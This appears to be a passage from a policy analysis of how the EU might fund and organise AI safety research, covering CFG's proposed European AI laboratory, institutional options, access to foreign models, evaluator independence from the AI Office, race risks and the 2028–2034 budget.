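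CFG supports its case by claiming that only 2% of AI research concerns safety, while the pharmaceutical industry spends about 90% of its research and development budget on safety testing and quality assurance. The comparison is weak because drug trials also test whether a medicine works, and the AI figure depends on what counts as safety research. CFG's earlier submission on RAISE also describes the 2% as a share of the AI industry's investment rather than of AI research. AI companies may well spend too little on safety, but these percentages can't show how much Europe should spend, and CFG doesn't propose an amount.

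### Access to foreign models

Some experts would rather secure access to American models than try to build a European equivalent. *A Transformative AI Strategy for Europe* (2026) makes guaranteed access to the most capable AI one of its three pillars, alongside economic strength and safety. It considers both options but concentrates on foreign models because a successful European project would be extremely expensive.

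According to the website of *A Transformative AI Strategy for Europe*, the economist Monika Schnitzer convened the senior experts behind the strategy, who include fellow economist Philippe Aghion, while Daniel Privitera of the KIRA Center led the editing. The group worked between May and September 2026 without funding or editorial direction from any company, government or EU institution. Industry experts commented on drafts but had no veto. The strategy has no official status, and its contributors don't necessarily agree with all of it.

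Securing access to foreign AI models could make the AI Act harder to enforce. If European hospitals and factories depend on an American model, the Commission may hesitate to restrict it, and the developer may threaten to withdraw it. A company could also sell Europe its latest model while refusing to let European evaluators test a version without safeguards. Any agreement on access should therefore cover testing, and Europe would need skilled evaluators to do it.

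### Which kind of institution?

The proposals rely on different types of institution. The EU could also create an in-house research institute beside the AI Office, similar to Britain's. The table compares how well each type of institution would suit research that supports the AI Act.

| Institution | Speed | Pay | Access to models and computing power | Independence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Many small grants | About a year for each round | Usually university salaries | Open-weight models and public supercomputers | Separate from the regulator, but dependent on developers for closed models |
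| Agile agency | Months for each programme once the agency exists | Flexible if its founding law allows | Similar to grants, with more money to rent computing power | Programme directors have wide freedom |
| Institute beside the AI Office | Months if it can avoid normal hiring rules | Needs an exception from EU pay scales | Could use the AI Office's legal powers | Separate from developers, but close to the Commission |
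| Large laboratory | Years for its own data centres | Flexible with the right legal form | Its own models and computers, but competitors may refuse access to theirs | Would have commercial interests of its own |

Small grants are the easiest to expand because the EU already awards them. But the Centre for Future Generations argues in its *Horizon Europe evaluation* that the EU spreads its research money too thinly and should put more of it into core funding for laboratories and networks. Core funding is especially important for tests that need updating for every new model.

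Administrative rules can slow even a new agency. Germany founded SPRIND in 2019, but according to CFG, the agency could only work like ARPA after a law in December 2023 exempted it from many of these rules. The EU would have to include these exemptions in its agency's founding law, or it could lose four years too.

For the large laboratory, CFG recommends a Joint Undertaking, a type of EU body that countries and private partners can fund together. EuroHPC, the Joint Undertaking that runs Europe's public supercomputers, began work only ten months after the Commission proposed it. The data centres would take longer, because getting permits for them takes more than four years, according to a Commission document that CFG cites. CFG suggests that RAISE could avoid this delay by starting with rented computers and existing centres, and the laboratory could do the same.

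A flexible legal form doesn't guarantee good staff either. EuroHPC could have offered better conditions but chose to adopt restrictive hiring rules. CFG cites EU auditors who found that EuroHPC had recruited only 21 additional people, for a total of 36. The AI Office has had similar problems and, in CFG's view, mostly had to settle for junior employees. Paying 100 experts an average of EUR 300,000 a year would cost EUR 30 million, less than 0.3% of the annual cost of CERN for AI, so the main obstacle is the pay rules rather than the amount of money.

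Safety research also needs much less computing power than a frontier laboratory would. CFG expects the AI gigafactories, the large data centres that the EU plans to help fund, to contain about 500,000 advanced chips in total. Member states and companies would control at least 83% of this computing power, leaving the EU with up to 85,000 chips. With 1% of the EU's chips, researchers would need about 19 hours to train a model of the size used in *Deep Ignorance*, the study that filtered dangerous biology out of training data.

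### Should the researchers work for the regulator?

The disagreement over an institute separate from the AI Office is mainly about access to models. Euronews (2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and other leading developers have preferred to let the British institute evaluate their models because it can't regulate them. A separate European institute might therefore get more access than researchers working directly for the AI Office.

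But if the institute promised developers complete confidentiality, it could discover a serious danger and be unable to tell the AI Office. A reasonable compromise would be to keep ordinary results and trade secrets confidential but require the institute to report any finding that suggested a serious systemic risk. Developers would know this condition in advance. If some cooperated less because of it, the AI Office could use its legal power to demand access.

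The institute would also need to decide how closely to work with Britain. *Looking Ahead* (Thurnherr, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) compares the mandates of the British institute and the AI Office and finds that they overlap. For each shared function, it considers whether the two should collaborate, coordinate, keep each other informed or stay separate. Working together on testing methods would save money and scarce expertise, but joint enforcement would be much harder because developers may have shared information with the British institute on the understanding that it wouldn't reach a regulator.

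Distance from the Commission would also help because the AI Office both supervises developers and helps to promote European AI. The Commission has asked it to organise expert advice for the Frontier AI Initiative, which is meant to improve Europe's competitiveness, sovereignty and security. Those experts include AI developers and investors. If a European model funded through the initiative later failed a safety test, the AI Office would have to act against a project it had helped to create. An institute with its own director, budget and right to publish could make the result harder to ignore.

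Such an institute is the strongest of the four options for enforcing the AI Act, because it would have permanent staff and the backing of the AI Office's legal powers. Grants or an agency would suit unusual ideas better, because urgent requests from the AI Office would tend to push those ideas aside at an institute.

### Would a large laboratory add to the race?

A European laboratory could make developers elsewhere hurry. CFG's blueprint says the laboratory should one day be able to advance the capabilities of the world's most powerful AI systems, and CLAIRE and euRobotics openly wanted to win. In Jensen and colleagues' model of AI subsidies, support that turns a distant follower into a serious competitor can lead its rivals to cut corners. The laboratory would also publish its early models openly, which would help other developers catch up.

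One reply is that Europe is too far behind to affect the race. OpenAI's expected spending on computing power in 2026 alone is more than CFG's entire three-year budget. But if the laboratory's models were too weak to worry American developers, they might also be too weak to show the dangers of the newest American models, which would weaken the case for the laboratory.

CFG gives a better answer, arguing that the leading companies all follow similar research strategies, which may not produce the safest systems. A public laboratory could explore designs they neglect, such as AI with mathematical limits on what it can do, without Europe having to match the most powerful models. The laboratory could still speed up the race if a new design were more capable as well as safer, but that risk is smaller than the risk from copying OpenAI with public money.

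Governments could reduce the risk further through the laboratory's founding rules. CFG proposes a plan that would automatically add oversight when the laboratory's models reached certain levels of capability. The plan could also forbid the laboratory from training a model more powerful than the best ones on the market unless its member countries first agreed that the safety benefits justified it.

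### Industrial policy with a safety label

Critics could also object that "trustworthy AI" is a more appealing name for a subsidy to European industry. CFG's blueprint would allow up to 75% of the laboratory's spending to go to scaling up models, applications and hardware. Private companies could pay for programmes that suited their interests and receive part of the intellectual property in return. The Tony Blair Institute's *Europe in the Age of AI* calls building a domestic alternative to every technology "economically infeasible", though it doesn't discuss this laboratory.

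CFG would reply that the two aims support each other, because companies won't use AI they can't trust. Combining them could also help politically. Governments might never spend billions on safety research alone, but they might pay for a project that also promised jobs and independence from American suppliers. Even if the laboratory received only a tenth of the lower budget figure (EUR 3 billion), its minimum share for foundational research would be EUR 750 million, more than 20 times the middle estimate for the EU's recent calls.

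However, a government can fund EUR 750 million of safety research without spending the other EUR 2.25 billion, so that money needs a separate justification. There may be a good one. In a European Parliament debate reported by Euronews, the Finnish MEP Aura Salla argued that Europe's dependence was mainly on foreign infrastructure, and new data centres could help with that. But ministers should judge that spending as industrial policy and compare it with other ways of helping European companies.

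The label is most misleading when safety and sales conflict. A more careful model may refuse more requests, cost more to run or reach the market later. If the laboratory's managers have to earn money from licences, they will face the same pressure as a private developer. Independent evaluators would need to test the laboratory's models, and the laboratory should lose funding if it spent less than the promised minimum on foundational research.

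### Money from 2028

Plans for the EU's next long-term budget, for 2028 to 2034, include a new research programme and a competitiveness fund. CFG expects this budget to offer much more freedom than the current one to pay for a large institution. But in its submission on Horizon Europe, it warned that the political focus on competitiveness could push research priorities aside. Safety research would be especially vulnerable if it had to compete with projects that promised new products.

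A separate budget line for the safety of general-purpose AI would reduce that risk. It would also let members of the European Parliament see how much the EU was spending without working it out from individual funding calls. The line should exclude compliance tests and the training of commercial models, or the Commission could increase the reported amount by relabelling other spending.

A useful programme would cost only a small fraction of what the large laboratories would. Matching the British institute's annual budget of about EUR 76 million for seven years would cost the EU about EUR 532 million, less than 2% of CFG's estimate for the first three years of CERN for AI.

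The timing also matters for the AI Office because at least one of its outside research contracts ends in December 2028. If the new programme takes as long to award money as the 2025 grants did, the Commission will have to publish the first call by the end of 2027 to have a replacement team ready when that contract ends.
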